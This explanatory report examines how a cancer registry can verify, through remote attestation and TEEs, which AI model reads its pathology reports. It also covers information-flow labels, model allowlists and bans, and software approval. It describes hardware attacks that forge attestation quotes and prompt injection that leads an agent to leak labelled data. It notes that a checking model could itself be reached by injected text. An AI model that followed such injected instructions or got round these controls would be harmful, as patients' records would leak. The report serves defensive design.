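| Battering RAM | Brief physical access | Under €50 | Intel's SGX provisioning key; forged AMD reports | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | The key behind SGX and TDX quotes; keys inside AMD virtual machines | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, through TDX, NVIDIA's confidential GPUs |
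| BadFuse | Control of the host and its firmware | No special equipment | The root seed behind AMD reports | AMD EPYC Milan |

A host can sometimes get its own code into an approved virtual machine without stealing a key. In the BadAML attack, the host gives the virtual machine a description of its hardware that contains small programs, which the kernel then runs. If the quote doesn't cover that description, all the measurements look right. According to the Ritual engineer's essay, Google's cloud publishes no signed reference values for these descriptions, although Intel's firmware can measure them. The registry's verifier should therefore check the description as well as the kernel and disk.

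### Trusting the manufacturer

Even if the chips' keys stay secret, the registry still has to trust the companies that certify the chips. According to Asad and colleagues, a registry relying on AMD must trust that the company put no backdoor in the silicon, guards its root keys, and issues authentic certificates. They describe the result as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one.

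A thief with a manufacturer's root key could certify an ordinary program as a genuine chip. The Ritual engineer also suggests, but admits this is speculative, that Intel and AMD keep key material for every processor they ship and that a government could force them to hand it over. A government with that material and access to a cloud operator's network could expose protected data. There is no public evidence that this has happened. A hospital registry may accept the risk, but a foreign ministry might not if it has to send its records to chips made under another government's laws.

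### When physical attacks are "out of scope"

Intel and AMD both put the memory-bus attacks outside their threat models. Intel (2025) noted that it had warned in 2021 that its server memory encryption gives limited protection against people with physical access, and none against tampering or replay. It therefore planned no CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw. AMD planned no firmware updates, according to the Ritual engineer's essay.

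Severity scores are misleading because manufacturers exclude physical attacks. TEE.fail has no score for this reason, although it let researchers forge quotes at will. Sardar and colleagues compare that missing score with the 7.5 for their TLS flaw and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing, but the comparison doesn't show that TEE.fail is less severe.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that such enclaves are supposed to resist attackers with physical access. Many people do use them for that reason, since their appeal is that a customer need not trust whoever runs the computer. Asad and colleagues give a more precise account of this trust, in which the customer distrusts the cloud company as the operator of the software but trusts it not to tamper with the machine.

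That bargain is sensible in a large, guarded cloud. The Ritual engineer describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and round-the-clock surveillance. An attacker would have to bring in an interposer, fit it to a running server and get the results out, and several people might notice. The cloud company also has little reason to try this itself, because a whistleblower could cost it far more than a cancer registry's records are worth. However, KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff or a government could get the necessary access.

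It makes much less sense when the party being checked owns the machine. The registry's contractor runs version 3 on its own servers and can open them whenever it likes. The registry originally worried that the company might substitute a model that costs a tenth as much to run. That would save 90% of the computing bill, so, ignoring labour, a $1,000 interposer pays for itself once the bill without substitution would have passed about $1,100. The extracted key then works on any computer until somebody revokes it.

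Blockchain networks ran into this problem first, because many of them let anyone with a valid quote join. The WireTap team used a forged quote to join one network's test system and received the secret that its confidentiality depended on. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had other checks on who could join or added them.

ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, advises users to stay cautious and include the remaining risks in their threat model. For the registry, this means listing who has physical access to the server. If the company being checked has that access, a quote is good evidence against an honest mistake or tampering by an outside hacker, but poor evidence against tampering by the company itself. A zero-knowledge proof would still reveal a swapped model, but only after that model had read the records.

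### What patches and revocation can repair

Patches work well for flaws in software and firmware. Shen and Qin list several attacks, such as CacheWarp and EntrySign, that AMD answered with updates and higher version numbers. A verifier can then refuse any machine that still reports the old version. The registry has to trust that the manufacturer has found the flaw and that the verifier keeps its lists current.

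Memory encryption is built into the processor's circuitry, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change it. Intel recommends enabling an integrity check in its newer Xeon processors, which can help against attacks like Battering RAM that redirect memory addresses. Intel doesn't claim that the check stops an interposer that only observes memory traffic.

AMD's partial fix for one attack did not stop another. In 2024, an attack called BadRAM used memory modules that reported twice their real size. AMD added a start-up test to catch this, and the attestation report now shows whether the machine has completed it. Battering RAM gets past the test because it becomes active only after start-up.

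After a theft, the manufacturer can revoke the certificate for the stolen key, and verifiers that check the revocation list will reject it. But somebody has to notice the theft first. Suppose the company extracts a key on 1 March and a researcher discovers the forgeries on 1 September. If Intel revokes the key that day but the verifier has a revocation list that is valid for another 30 days, the verifier could accept forged quotes until 1 October, seven months after the theft.

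BadFuse is harder to handle because it affects a whole product line, and nobody can tell which Milan processors have lost their seeds. AMD certifies each processor family separately, so the registry could refuse all reports from Milan chips. This would exclude many uncompromised machines, but it is the only safe rule if the registry doesn't trust the host's administrators.

### Proving where a machine is and who controls it

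A standard quote doesn't show where the processor is. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and the Ritual engineer points out that he could run the same firmware in his basement and get an attestation that looks the same. Several designs try to add information about location.

*Proof of Cloud* combines the chip maker's evidence with the cloud provider's. The provider certifies the security chip (TPM) in each of its servers, or a virtual version of that chip. The TPM and TDX both record how the virtual machine started, so a verifier can compare the two records to check that they describe the same machine. This stops a company from combining a quote from its own server with a TPM statement from a rented one. The paper's prototype runs on Intel machines in Google's cloud. AMD's chips don't yet record enough after start-up for the comparison to work.

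The design treats the data centre as a disinterested third party that would lose more from an attack than it could gain. It also relies on the TPM. Sakurai points out that TPMs have had flaws, and cites a time of about 300 to 550 milliseconds to get a statement from one.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate group of organisations, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. For now, the register relies on people who visit a machine and confirm who controls it. This can cover providers that refuse to sign anything, but sending people to every processor is slow and expensive.

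With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, the owner of a machine vouches for it by signing a certificate that contains the machine's unique identifier. That identifier also appears in Intel's certificate for the machine, and the verifier checks that the two match. If the owner resets the machine to its factory state, the machine gets a new identifier, and endorsements of the old one stop working.

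Sakurai's TEE Anchor uses the same idea but covers AMD and Arm as well as Intel:

1. An organisation reads the unique chip ID of each of its processors from evidence that the manufacturer signed.
2. It issues its own certificate for that ID and publishes the certificate.
3. A verifier checks a quote in the usual way, then compares the chip ID in the evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate.
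4. The verifier can also check the organisation's own revocation list, so the organisation can withdraw a machine without waiting for Intel or AMD.

A stolen attestation key doesn't get around the comparison, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. An attacker who extracts a key from a server in their garage can forge measurements, but the forged quote still carries that server's chip ID. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests.

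Neither scheme measures where a chip is. The certificate shows that an organisation registered the chip, and the registry has to trust that the chip is still in that organisation's building. If the organisation sells a server and forgets to revoke the certificate, the buyer can take as long as they like to open the server and it will still pass. Somebody could also have extracted the key before the organisation bought the machine, so Sakurai suggests resetting the key before use if the chip allows it.

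| Repair | What the registry must trust instead | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | The manufacturer to find and fix flaws, and the verifier to refuse old versions | Memory-bus attacks, and root seeds that attackers have already stolen |
| Key revocation | Somebody to notice the theft and report it | Every theft that nobody has noticed |
| *Proof of Cloud* | The cloud provider's guards, its certificates and the TPM | An insider or a government with access to the building |
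| The Alliance's register | The witnesses, and the organisations that run the register | Changes after the visit |
| Ownership endorsements | The owner's physical security and its signing key | An owner who attacks its own machine |
| TEE Anchor | The organisation that registered the chip, and its revocation list | The same, across more makes of chip |

BadFuse also gets past the proofs of location and ownership, because it needs no physical access. A rogue administrator could take the root seed from a Milan server however well the building is guarded. The forged report would carry the right chip ID, which the building's owner would have endorsed in good faith.

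The big cloud providers differ in what they already sign. The Ritual engineer found no signature from Google that ties ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines to its data centres, though Google was reportedly working on one. Microsoft's Azure supplies such a signature, but adds a layer of its own software that customers can't fully check. Amazon signs everything for its Nitro enclaves, which have no encrypted memory, so the customer has to trust Amazon both to secure the building and to keep the enclaves isolated.

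An ownership endorsement from the registry's contractor would be accurate but nearly useless, because it would only confirm that the company under suspicion has the machine. The registry needs an endorsement from someone with nothing to gain from swapping the model. It could require the contractor to rent servers from a cloud provider that endorses its hardware, or install a server in its own building and let the contractor manage the software remotely. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which users approve individual processors they know are in secure places. The registry would then keep a list of approved chips as well as its list of approved software, and update it whenever the cloud provider replaced a server.

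## What keeps data from travelling on after an approved AI has read it?

Suppose the quote is genuine, the server is in a guarded building and version 3 is running on it. The registry releases a pathology report, and the approved program now has a readable copy. The checks so far control who gets that copy but not what the program does with it, and the report can travel on in three ordinary ways.

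The program might write the report to a log. Serving software often records failed requests so that engineers can find out what went wrong. If a long report causes an error, its text ends up in a file that the company's support staff can open.

The program might also pass the report to another system. For example, the company may have set it up to send difficult cases to version 4, which the registry never admitted. Version 4 would then read the hardest few thousand reports.

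Finally, the company might save the reports as training examples for version 5. A model can sometimes reproduce passages it was trained on, and the company can copy version 5's weights anywhere, even after the registry's access token has expired.

### Closing the exits

The registry can prevent much of this by approving only a virtual machine that limits its own outgoing connections. The image's list of permitted destinations contains only the registry's server, and the kernel drops all other traffic. If the quote covers both the kernel and the list, the company can't add a destination without changing the measurements. The limit has to be inside the virtual machine, because the company could switch off a firewall anywhere else in its network without affecting the quote.

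A list of addresses is not enough, because the company's hypervisor carries the traffic and could redirect it to another machine. The program must also check the recipient's certificate before it sends anything and, if the recipient is another AI system, that system's quote. The image can encrypt its logs with a key that it creates at start-up and keeps only in protected memory, so the logs become unreadable once the machine shuts down. With these limits in place, the company has no readable reports on which to train version 5.

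All of this assumes that the approved program is sound. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats that its design for confidential AI does not protect against, including payload logging by the application (the approved program recording the text it processes), vulnerable inference code, and a malicious virtual machine image from the model's provider. If the registry's reviewer overlooks a crash reporter that sends the last request to the company's monitoring service, and that service is on the permitted list, every quote will still be valid because the leaking program is running unaltered.

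NVIDIA leaves this problem to the data's owner, who decides where outputs go and how long logs last, and to the application's developer, who has to write software that follows those decisions. NVIDIA expects that the parties can usually agree on network paths and logging rules without full access to each other's source code, but it accepts that code handling customers' data may need a source review or an outside audit.

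Pathology reports surely justify reviewing the model server's code, but there is a great deal of it. It would be more practical to put a small program at the only exit and review that program most carefully. If it lets out nothing except one of the 16 stage codes, data carelessly logged elsewhere in the image can't leave. A server built to leak could still send one bit per report to anyone watching the traffic by delaying some answers by a second and not others, which adds up to 37.5 kilobytes over 300,000 reports. Releasing the answers in large batches at fixed times would remove most of this channel.

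### Labels that follow the data

A list of destinations treats all data alike, even though the registry would let anyone see the staging manual. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and checks the label wherever data could leave. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) explains that the label can record who may see the data (confidentiality) and which sources influenced it (integrity).

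Anything computed from labelled data inherits the restrictions of all its inputs. If each label is a list of permitted readers, the rule is

readers(output) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2) ∩ …

where ∩ keeps only the readers that appear on every list. Suppose the registry and Hospital A may read one report, and the registry and Hospital B may read another. Only the registry may read a comparison of the two. If the program tries to send the comparison to Hospital A, the check fails.

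Rewriting data doesn't remove its label. *SPA* (2026), a system that checks an agent's plan against the labels, treats a summary of an untrustworthy email as being as untrustworthy as the email itself. It also accounts for the conditions under which an action happens. For example, if an agent emails a clinic only when a report shows that a patient's cancer has spread, even a blank email would reveal the diagnosis, so the email gets the same restrictions as the report.

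Integrity labels help against prompt injection. In an example from *Language-Based Agent Control*, an agent's label changes to "phony.com" after it reads data from that source, and an error then stops it from writing to a destination that accepts only data from the user. The registry could likewise mark any report that an outside office had commented on, and refuse lookups that depend on it.

### Why labels spread in a language model

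An engineer can trace which inputs affect which outputs in an ordinary program, but a language model computes each new token from everything in its context, so any earlier text may have influenced any later word. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) therefore gives each response the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions the model received. The paper describes this approach as safe but possibly stricter than necessary.

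Here is what happens if version 3 works through everything in one long conversation:

| Version 3 reads | Who may read that text | Who may read what version 3 writes next |
|---|---|---|
| The staging manual | Anyone | Anyone |
| A report from Hospital A | Registry, Hospital A | Registry, Hospital A |
| A report from Hospital B | Registry, Hospital B | Registry |
| A question about the manual's latest edition | Anyone | Registry |

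The last answer probably contains only an edition number, yet neither hospital is allowed to see it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this as label explosion. Eventually every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another.

Strict labels would also block a lookup the registry needs, because the lookup uses a date of diagnosis from a report that the lookup service isn't permitted to read. The registry has to make an exception for the date alone. Since lookups can contain only a date, a hijacked model can't use the exception to send a name.

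Clearing the context after each report keeps Hospital A's restrictions from applying to Hospital B's results. Another remedy uses two models. One plans the work and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, while the other reads the text and has no tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that the planning model's label stays permissive because untrusted data never enters its context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a method from Siddiqui and colleagues, who instead find the messages that influenced a response and generate it again from those alone. The new response is about as useful and can have a less restrictive label.

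*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes softer labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each input. This is hard to estimate for free text but easier for the registry's stage codes. At 4 bits each, 300,000 codes can carry at most 150 kilobytes, about as much as 30 full reports.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps the strict tracking but adds a check by a language model. Ordinary code logs the ID of every record the agent has read. Before any text goes out, a separate model call compares it with those records. This can catch a paraphrase or coded reference that a search for names and numbers would miss. The paper says the design guarantees confidentiality however the agent understood its task, which seems too strong, since the final comparison is a model's judgement. The checking model also reads the records themselves, so an injection hidden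 in one of them could reach it too.

Labels work only inside the system that enforces them. If the registry's program sends a labelled report to a partner whose software ignores labels, the label no longer protects the report. Attestation helps here because the program can first require a quote showing that the partner's software enforces the same rules.

### When the data ends up in new weights

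By the logic of labels, a model trained on 300,000 confidential reports should carry the restrictions of all of them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already applies a rule of this kind to human genomic data that it shares only with approved researchers. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classes generative models trained on such data, including their weights, as "Data Derivatives". Approved researchers:

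- may not enter the data into public generative AI tools;
- may train a model on the data if NIH has approved that use;
- may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved;
- may not keep the model after the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project.

If the registry adopted these terms, the company would need permission to train version 5 on the reports, could not offer that version to other customers, and would have to delete it when the contract ended.

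The NIH rule doesn't require remote attestation. Researchers do have to "attest" that their institution's computers meet a NIST security standard, SP 800-171, according to COGR, an association of American research institutions. But they make this declaration themselves, without a chip signing it.

Remote attestation cannot prove that the weights were deleted, since a quote describes one machine and a copy might be on another. A stricter design would train the model inside a TEE that writes out only encrypted weights, and would release the decryption key only to systems that pass attestation. When the contract ended, the registry would destroy the key, and every remaining copy would be useless. This works only if the weights and the key never left protected memory in readable form.

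NIH meant its limits on sharing and keeping models to last until it issued fuller guidance. In May 2025, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked how to stop models from leaking the data while still encouraging their development. That December, NIH (2025) proposed a wider policy that would require data repositories to review requests in advance, authenticate requesters, and meet SP 800-171 or an equivalent. The policy would not require proof of which software will read the data. Comments closed on 18 March 2026, according to NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026), and NIH has not announced a final version.

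### Europe's secure processing environments

European law goes further and confines the computation itself. Under the European Union's European Health Data Space Regulation, a researcher who wants to reuse patients' records applies to a national health data access body for a permit. Article 73 allows access under that permit only inside a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that the researcher logs in to. The environment must:

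- admit only the people named in the permit, each with a unique identity;
- use state-of-the-art measures against unauthorised reading, copying or removal of data;
- keep logs of access and activities, with access logs kept for at least a year;
- undergo regular audits, including by third parties.

The access body also reviews whatever researchers want to download, and only non-personal data, such as a table of survival rates, may leave. A model trained inside the environment is harder to judge because the access body would have to decide whether its weights still contain personal data. The environment's copy of the records must be deleted within six months after the permit expires.

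Article 73 requires a list of natural persons, so an AI agent would presumably work under one of their accounts, and replacing version 3 of the agent with version 4 would not change the list. The article doesn't mention attestation, and the requirement for state-of-the-art measures allows it but doesn't require it.

*Technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments* (2026) is a non-binding specification from TEHDAS2, a joint European project that prepares for the new system. It calls for user environments with no open connections, much like the registry's restricted virtual machine, and for logs of all access and data transfers. It also states that no technical measure can ensure that authorised users behave properly, and warns that researchers may copy data from their screens if the official route is too cumbersome. An AI agent wouldn't copy data out of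 impatience, but it can copy far more than a person can by hand.

The regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025, and the Portuguese health ministry agency SPMS (2025) lists further milestones in 2027, 2029, 2031 and 2035. Under the adopted text, most of the rules on reusing records apply from March 2029. The European Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set the technical requirements for secure processing environments and could still include attestation in them. The rules would probably not govern the registry's contractor in any case, because it processes reports on the registry's behalf and doesn't apply for its own permit.

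### Moving the AI to the data

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes the European regulation as a shift from transferring data to giving access to it in a controlled place. The registry could give this kind of access by buying a server and running version 3 in its own building.

| | Reports go to the company | Version 3 comes to the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Who can open the server | The company | The registry |
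| Who may need a quote | The registry, to protect its reports | The developer, if its weights are secret |
| What leaves the registry | Whole reports | Nothing, unless the program has outside connections |
| Who buys and maintains the GPUs | The company | The registry |

The registry already has the weights of version 3, so that model's developer takes on no new risk. A developer with secret weights would face the risk the registry faced before, because it would be sending its most valuable file to a machine that somebody else could open.

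Buying GPUs for one job of 300,000 reports may be wasteful, but several registries could share a server in a secure processing environment. Registries that can't pool their records can use federated learning, which trains a model at each site and sends out only the changes to its weights. Those changes can still carry traces of patients' records, so the sites need rules for them too. *Draft technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2025) calls federated computing an active research area. The European regulation doesn't require federated computing, although TEHDAS2 has urged the Commission to support distributed processing.

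An outside AI sometimes needs an answer but not the records behind it. The European regulation lets applicants ask for anonymised statistics without seeing the underlying data. NIH's proposal gives the example of the TOPMed Imputation Server. Researchers upload partial genetic data, and the server fills in the gaps using a protected collection of genomes that they can't download. It encrypts the results and deletes the data after seven days.

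Answers can also leak private data. If the registry reports that a town has 41 lung cancer patients, and then that 40 of them are under 90, an agent can infer that exactly one is 90 or older. In a small town, that may be enough to identify the patient. An agent can ask thousands of such questions in an hour, so the registry would need to limit which combinations of questions it answers as well as what each answer reveals.

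Running version 3 in the registry's own building doesn't by itself stop data from leaving. If the program still sends crash reports to the company's monitoring service, patients' records will leave with them.

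## Who decides which AI software is approved?

The registry's policy admits one software image and one set of weights, each identified by its hash. Somebody has to choose those hashes and replace them whenever the software changes. A chip signs its measurements the same way whatever the policy contains, so whoever edits the policy decides which AI systems are admitted.

### One approval from start to finish

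Suppose the contractor wants approval for the virtual machine image that runs version 3. The process could go like this:

1. The contractor compiles the image from source code and records the exact version of every tool it used. Compilers often insert the time of day or arrange files in a different order on each run, which changes the hash, so the engineers remove these differences. Anyone who repeats the build then gets an identical image. Engineers call this a reproducible build.
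2. The contractor publishes the source code and the image's measurement.
3. An auditor reads the code, rebuilds the image and compares the measurements. Without the rebuild, the auditor would know that the code was sound but not that the image came from it.
4. The auditor signs an approval containing the hashes of the image and weights, the checks performed, the permitted use and an expiry date.
5. The registry adds the hashes to its policy, and its verifier uses them as reference values.
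6. When a new image is ready, the auditor repeats the work and the registry deletes the old hash. If the auditor finds a serious flaw before then, it signs a withdrawal, which the verifier has to look for. If everybody forgets about the image, the approval expires.

An auditor can check code by rebuilding it, but can't check a large model's weights this way. Training the model again would be very expensive, and small differences in rounding would almost certainly produce different weights. The auditor can only hash the weights file and test the model.

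The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit. Nobody can audit everything, so it suggests either having one audit that all of a vendor's customers rely on or publishing the software so that anyone can inspect it.

Several organisations could take part in the approval, and each has a reason not to be left in sole charge:

| Organisation | What it can contribute | Why it shouldn't decide alone |
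|---|---|---|
| Developer | The hash of the genuine weights | It earns money from every approval |
| Chip maker | Reference values for its own firmware | It knows nothing about the model |
| Cloud company | Records of which machine runs which version | It would be vouching for its own machines |
| Auditor | A review of the code and tests of the model | The developer often pays the auditor |
| Regulator | One standard for everybody, and legal power to demand documents | It may be slow, or under political pressure |
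| Data holder | A judgement about acceptable uses of its data | It may have no engineers |

The registry could require signatures from both the developer and an auditor and still make the final decision itself. It should check that the signatories are independent of each other. The Trusted Computing Group notes that collusion is less likely when chip vendors and cloud operators are separate companies, but that cloud companies increasingly make their own chips.

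### Allowlists, blocklists and fine-tuned models

An allowlist admits only the models on it, while a blocklist admits any model that isn't on it. Changing one weight in a model changes its hash, so an altered copy of an approved model no longer matches the registry's allowlist and is refused. The same change would get a banned model past a blocklist.

There are an enormous number of ways to disguise a model. For example, a model with 8 billion weights, stored in a 16-gigabyte file, can be altered in 8 billion ways by flipping the last bit of a single weight, which makes no practical difference to its answers. A blocklist covering all of these versions would need 256 gigabytes for the hashes alone. Flipping the last bits of two weights gives about 3 × 10¹⁹ versions.

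A blocklist of hashes can still catch an employee who downloads a banned model without knowing about the ban. It is nearly useless against anyone who alters the model for any reason, because the altered copy would have a new hash. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that stripping the safeguards from the newest open model of Zhipu, a Chinese developer, takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

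If an allowlist identifies models by hash, every fine-tuned version of an open model needs its own approval. If 40 hospitals each fine-tune an approved model on their own notes once a month, they produce 480 new hashes a year, and most of those models are probably harmless. The registry could approve the base model once and review only the small adapter files, but it would still have to test each adapter with the base model, because an adapter can change any answer. It could instead approve a training procedure and admit any model with a signed record showing that the procedure produced it. This would be less work, but a hospital with unusual notes could then produce a model that nobody has tested.

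Removing a model from an allowlist also works when nobody can recall the model. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A thousand copies of version 3 might remain in use after the registry deletes that version's hash from its allowlist, but none of them could get the registry's records.

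### Which model lies beneath a product?

Most lawmakers who want to exclude a model also want to exclude models derived from it. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, released a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the inquiry covered where the models come from, how their developers trained them and how companies acquire them.

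Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports 12 recommendations. One is to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Others are a standard for where models are sourced and an "AI bill of materials", presumably a list of a product's components. The chairmen admit that models are hard to trace. A company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

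This had already happened with Cursor, a coding tool whose maker was one of three companies the committees investigated. In March, Cursor launched a model called Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that it was based on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor did not mention this at launch and confirmed it after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model was used for the base model. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and called the arrangement an authorized commercial partnership in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026).

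A buyer who had hashed Composer 2's weights would have found no match with Kimi. Townsend (2026), in *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports similar concerns from Cisco, whose researchers found that country-of-origin labels can obscure the models a product depends on. The right evidence depends on what the product took from the banned model:

| What the product contains | Would a hash reveal it? | What else could |
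|---|---|---|
| The banned model's exact weights | Yes | A quote that covers the weights |
| The same weights, rounded or converted to another format | No | Comparing the two sets of weights |
| A fine-tuned version | No | Comparing the weights, or signed training records |
| A new model trained on the banned model's answers | No | Records of the training data |
| Ordinary code that the banned model helped to write | No | Mostly the developer's word |

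Comparing weights works because fine-tuning usually changes most of them only slightly. Extensive further training makes the weights less similar, and a developer can hide the similarity by reordering the model's internal units, which rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers. Sellers may also refuse to share their weights. In that case, a small attested program could compare the secret weights with the public model inside a TEE and reveal only how similar they are. Fingerprint tests on the model's answers may provide more evidence.

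Signed training records can show that a model descends from an approved one. Showing that it has no banned ancestor is harder, because the records must cover every step back to the random numbers with which training began. If a step is missing, a banned model could have been used at that step.

### How existing bans are checked

*The bans now in force rely mainly on paperwork.* Section 1532 of the US defense authorization act for 2026 gave the Pentagon 30 days to require the removal of AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer. It also bars contractors from using that AI in their work for the Pentagon. The text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* also covers "successor" AI and companies in which High Flyer directly or indirectly owns at least 20%. It allows waivers for research, testing and critical missions but sets out no method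 for checking compliance.

For other companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the section only requires the Secretary of Defense to consider issuing guidance, and contractors are bound only if he issues it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* overstates this by summarising the section as also banning systems from those countries.

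In *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), the law firm Freshfields expects that contractors will have to certify their compliance, at the risk of prosecution or lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. Freshfields also warns that the scope of "successor AI" is unclear. The term might cover an American company's fine-tuned copy of a DeepSeek model, or only DeepSeek's own next release.

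In a separate ban, the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any third-party products developed using DeepSeek, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). Read literally, the order covers every row of the table above, including code that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the order dates from late July but became public only on 19 October.

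Chan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* that one of the government's reasons for the ban was that DeepSeek has servers in China. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own app, but a much weaker reason to avoid a downloaded copy of the weights in an American data centre, particularly inside an attested virtual machine that can't open outside connections. The chairmen also worry that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, and restricting connections would not fix a model that gives subtly bad answers.

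The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, has proposed rules for language models that handle government data. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that the March version prohibited foreign components, while the June version tells contractors to maximise their use of models that meet certain criteria. These criteria allow incidental foreign components, but no adversary government may influence or control the developer of the core model. Composer 2 would be a hard case because its base model is surely not an incidental component.

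Under the June draft, a contractor can show compliance by passing the requirements on to its suppliers or by collecting "attestations" from them, which here are written declarations that don't involve a chip. The contractor need not disclose the model's weights. The government may test the model for bias, truthfulness and safety, which might show that it is a poor model but not which models it was derived from. The clause is not yet in force, as GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) only requests comments.

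Unlike a hash, a contractor's written declaration can cover the model's whole history, and it gives the government someone to sue. Attestation could add evidence that the declared model is the one running. For example, a bill of materials could list the hashes of the model's weights and of each earlier model it was derived from, and the contractor's servers could supply attestation quotes that match the current model's hash.

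### An urgent security update

Suppose the contractor stages 10,000 reports a day, and on Monday morning a researcher publishes a flaw that lets an attacker read the approved image's memory. The contractor needs one day to build a corrected image, the auditor needs two days to review it, and installation takes another day. The registry has three choices:

| Rule | Reports delayed | Reports read by the flawed image | Reports read by unreviewed code |
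|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the old image at once | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Allow a grace period of seven days | 0 | 40,000 to 70,000 | 0 |
| Refuse the old image and admit the new one before the review | 20,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The higher figure for the grace period applies if the contractor installs the correction on the last day. In the third row, the contractor installs the new image while the auditor is still reading the code.

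The first two choices can be compared with a rough calculation. Let p be the daily chance that an attacker exploits the flaw, L the cost of a breach and C the daily cost of stopping work. Refusing the old image at once is better if

p × L > C

If a breach would cost the registry $5 million and a day's delay costs $2,000, the registry should stop work whenever the daily chance of an attack is above 1 in 2,500. The chance is probably higher than that once a flaw is public. A day's interruption might cost $200,000 at a hospital that uses an agent to catch dangerous drug combinations. If a breach would also cost the hospital $5 million, it should keep the old image running unless the daily chance of an attack is above 4%. The hospital could also block the agent's access to everything except prescriptions until the correction is in place.

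Skipping the review is risky. In 2024, a faulty automatic update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers around the world. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, put the losses at $5.4 billion to $10 billion. The Trusted Computing Group also warns that one bad software update can make a whole fleet of machines unsafe, however good the hardware is.

To save time, the registry could accept any image that the developer has signed with a version number above a set minimum. Updates would not require a change to the list, and raising the minimum would block every older version. But the developer could also sign an image that the registry would never have approved. GSA's draft gives contractors even more discretion. They must give 30 days' notice of a planned change to a model, but in an emergency they may make the change and notify the government immediately. A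 list of hashes doesn't allow this exception, because the new hash must be on the list before the changed model can get access.

The registry must eventually delete the old hash, whichever rule it chooses. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the server could reinstall the flawed image and present a valid quote.

### What transparency logs expose

The company, perhaps under pressure from a government, might produce a special image that copies the registry's records, and persuade the auditor to sign it. The signature would be genuine, and no other customer would see the image. A transparency log makes this hard to hide. It is a public list that its operator can add to, but nobody can change or remove an entry without being detected.

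The log is a Merkle tree, the same structure that Tinfoil uses for weights. Each entry is the hash of an approved image, and the operator regularly signs the root of the tree. To prove that an image is in a log with a million entries, the company supplies about 20 hashes, which the registry's verifier combines to reach the signed root. Another short proof shows that today's tree contains yesterday's unchanged. If the registry's policy accepts only logged images, the company has to enter the special image in the log, where the developer, other customers and journalists can find it.

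A dishonest operator could keep two logs, showing the registry the one that contains the special image and showing everyone else the one that doesn't. Independent witnesses can catch this by collecting and comparing the signed roots.

Somebody still has to read the log, because the Trusted Computing Group says that it guarantees only that an operator can't secretly deploy a malicious build, not that anyone inspected the software. Readers can tell from a bare hash that an image exists, but they need the image or its source code to find out what it does.

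Others may also see a log entry too late to object. If the company logs the special image at 9:00, it could have the records by 9:05. The registry could require every entry to be at least two days old, which would give others time to object but also delay urgent fixes by two days. Because the log is public, attackers can also compare a new image with the old one to find the flaw it fixes, then look for servers that haven't installed the new image.

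### The dispute over trusted computing

People have argued about who should control lists of approved software since companies began putting security chips in PCs. Richard Stallman, the free software activist, called the technology "treacherous computing" because it secures a computer against its owner. For example, a record company could send songs only to player software that enforced its rules, and the computer's owner could not substitute another player.

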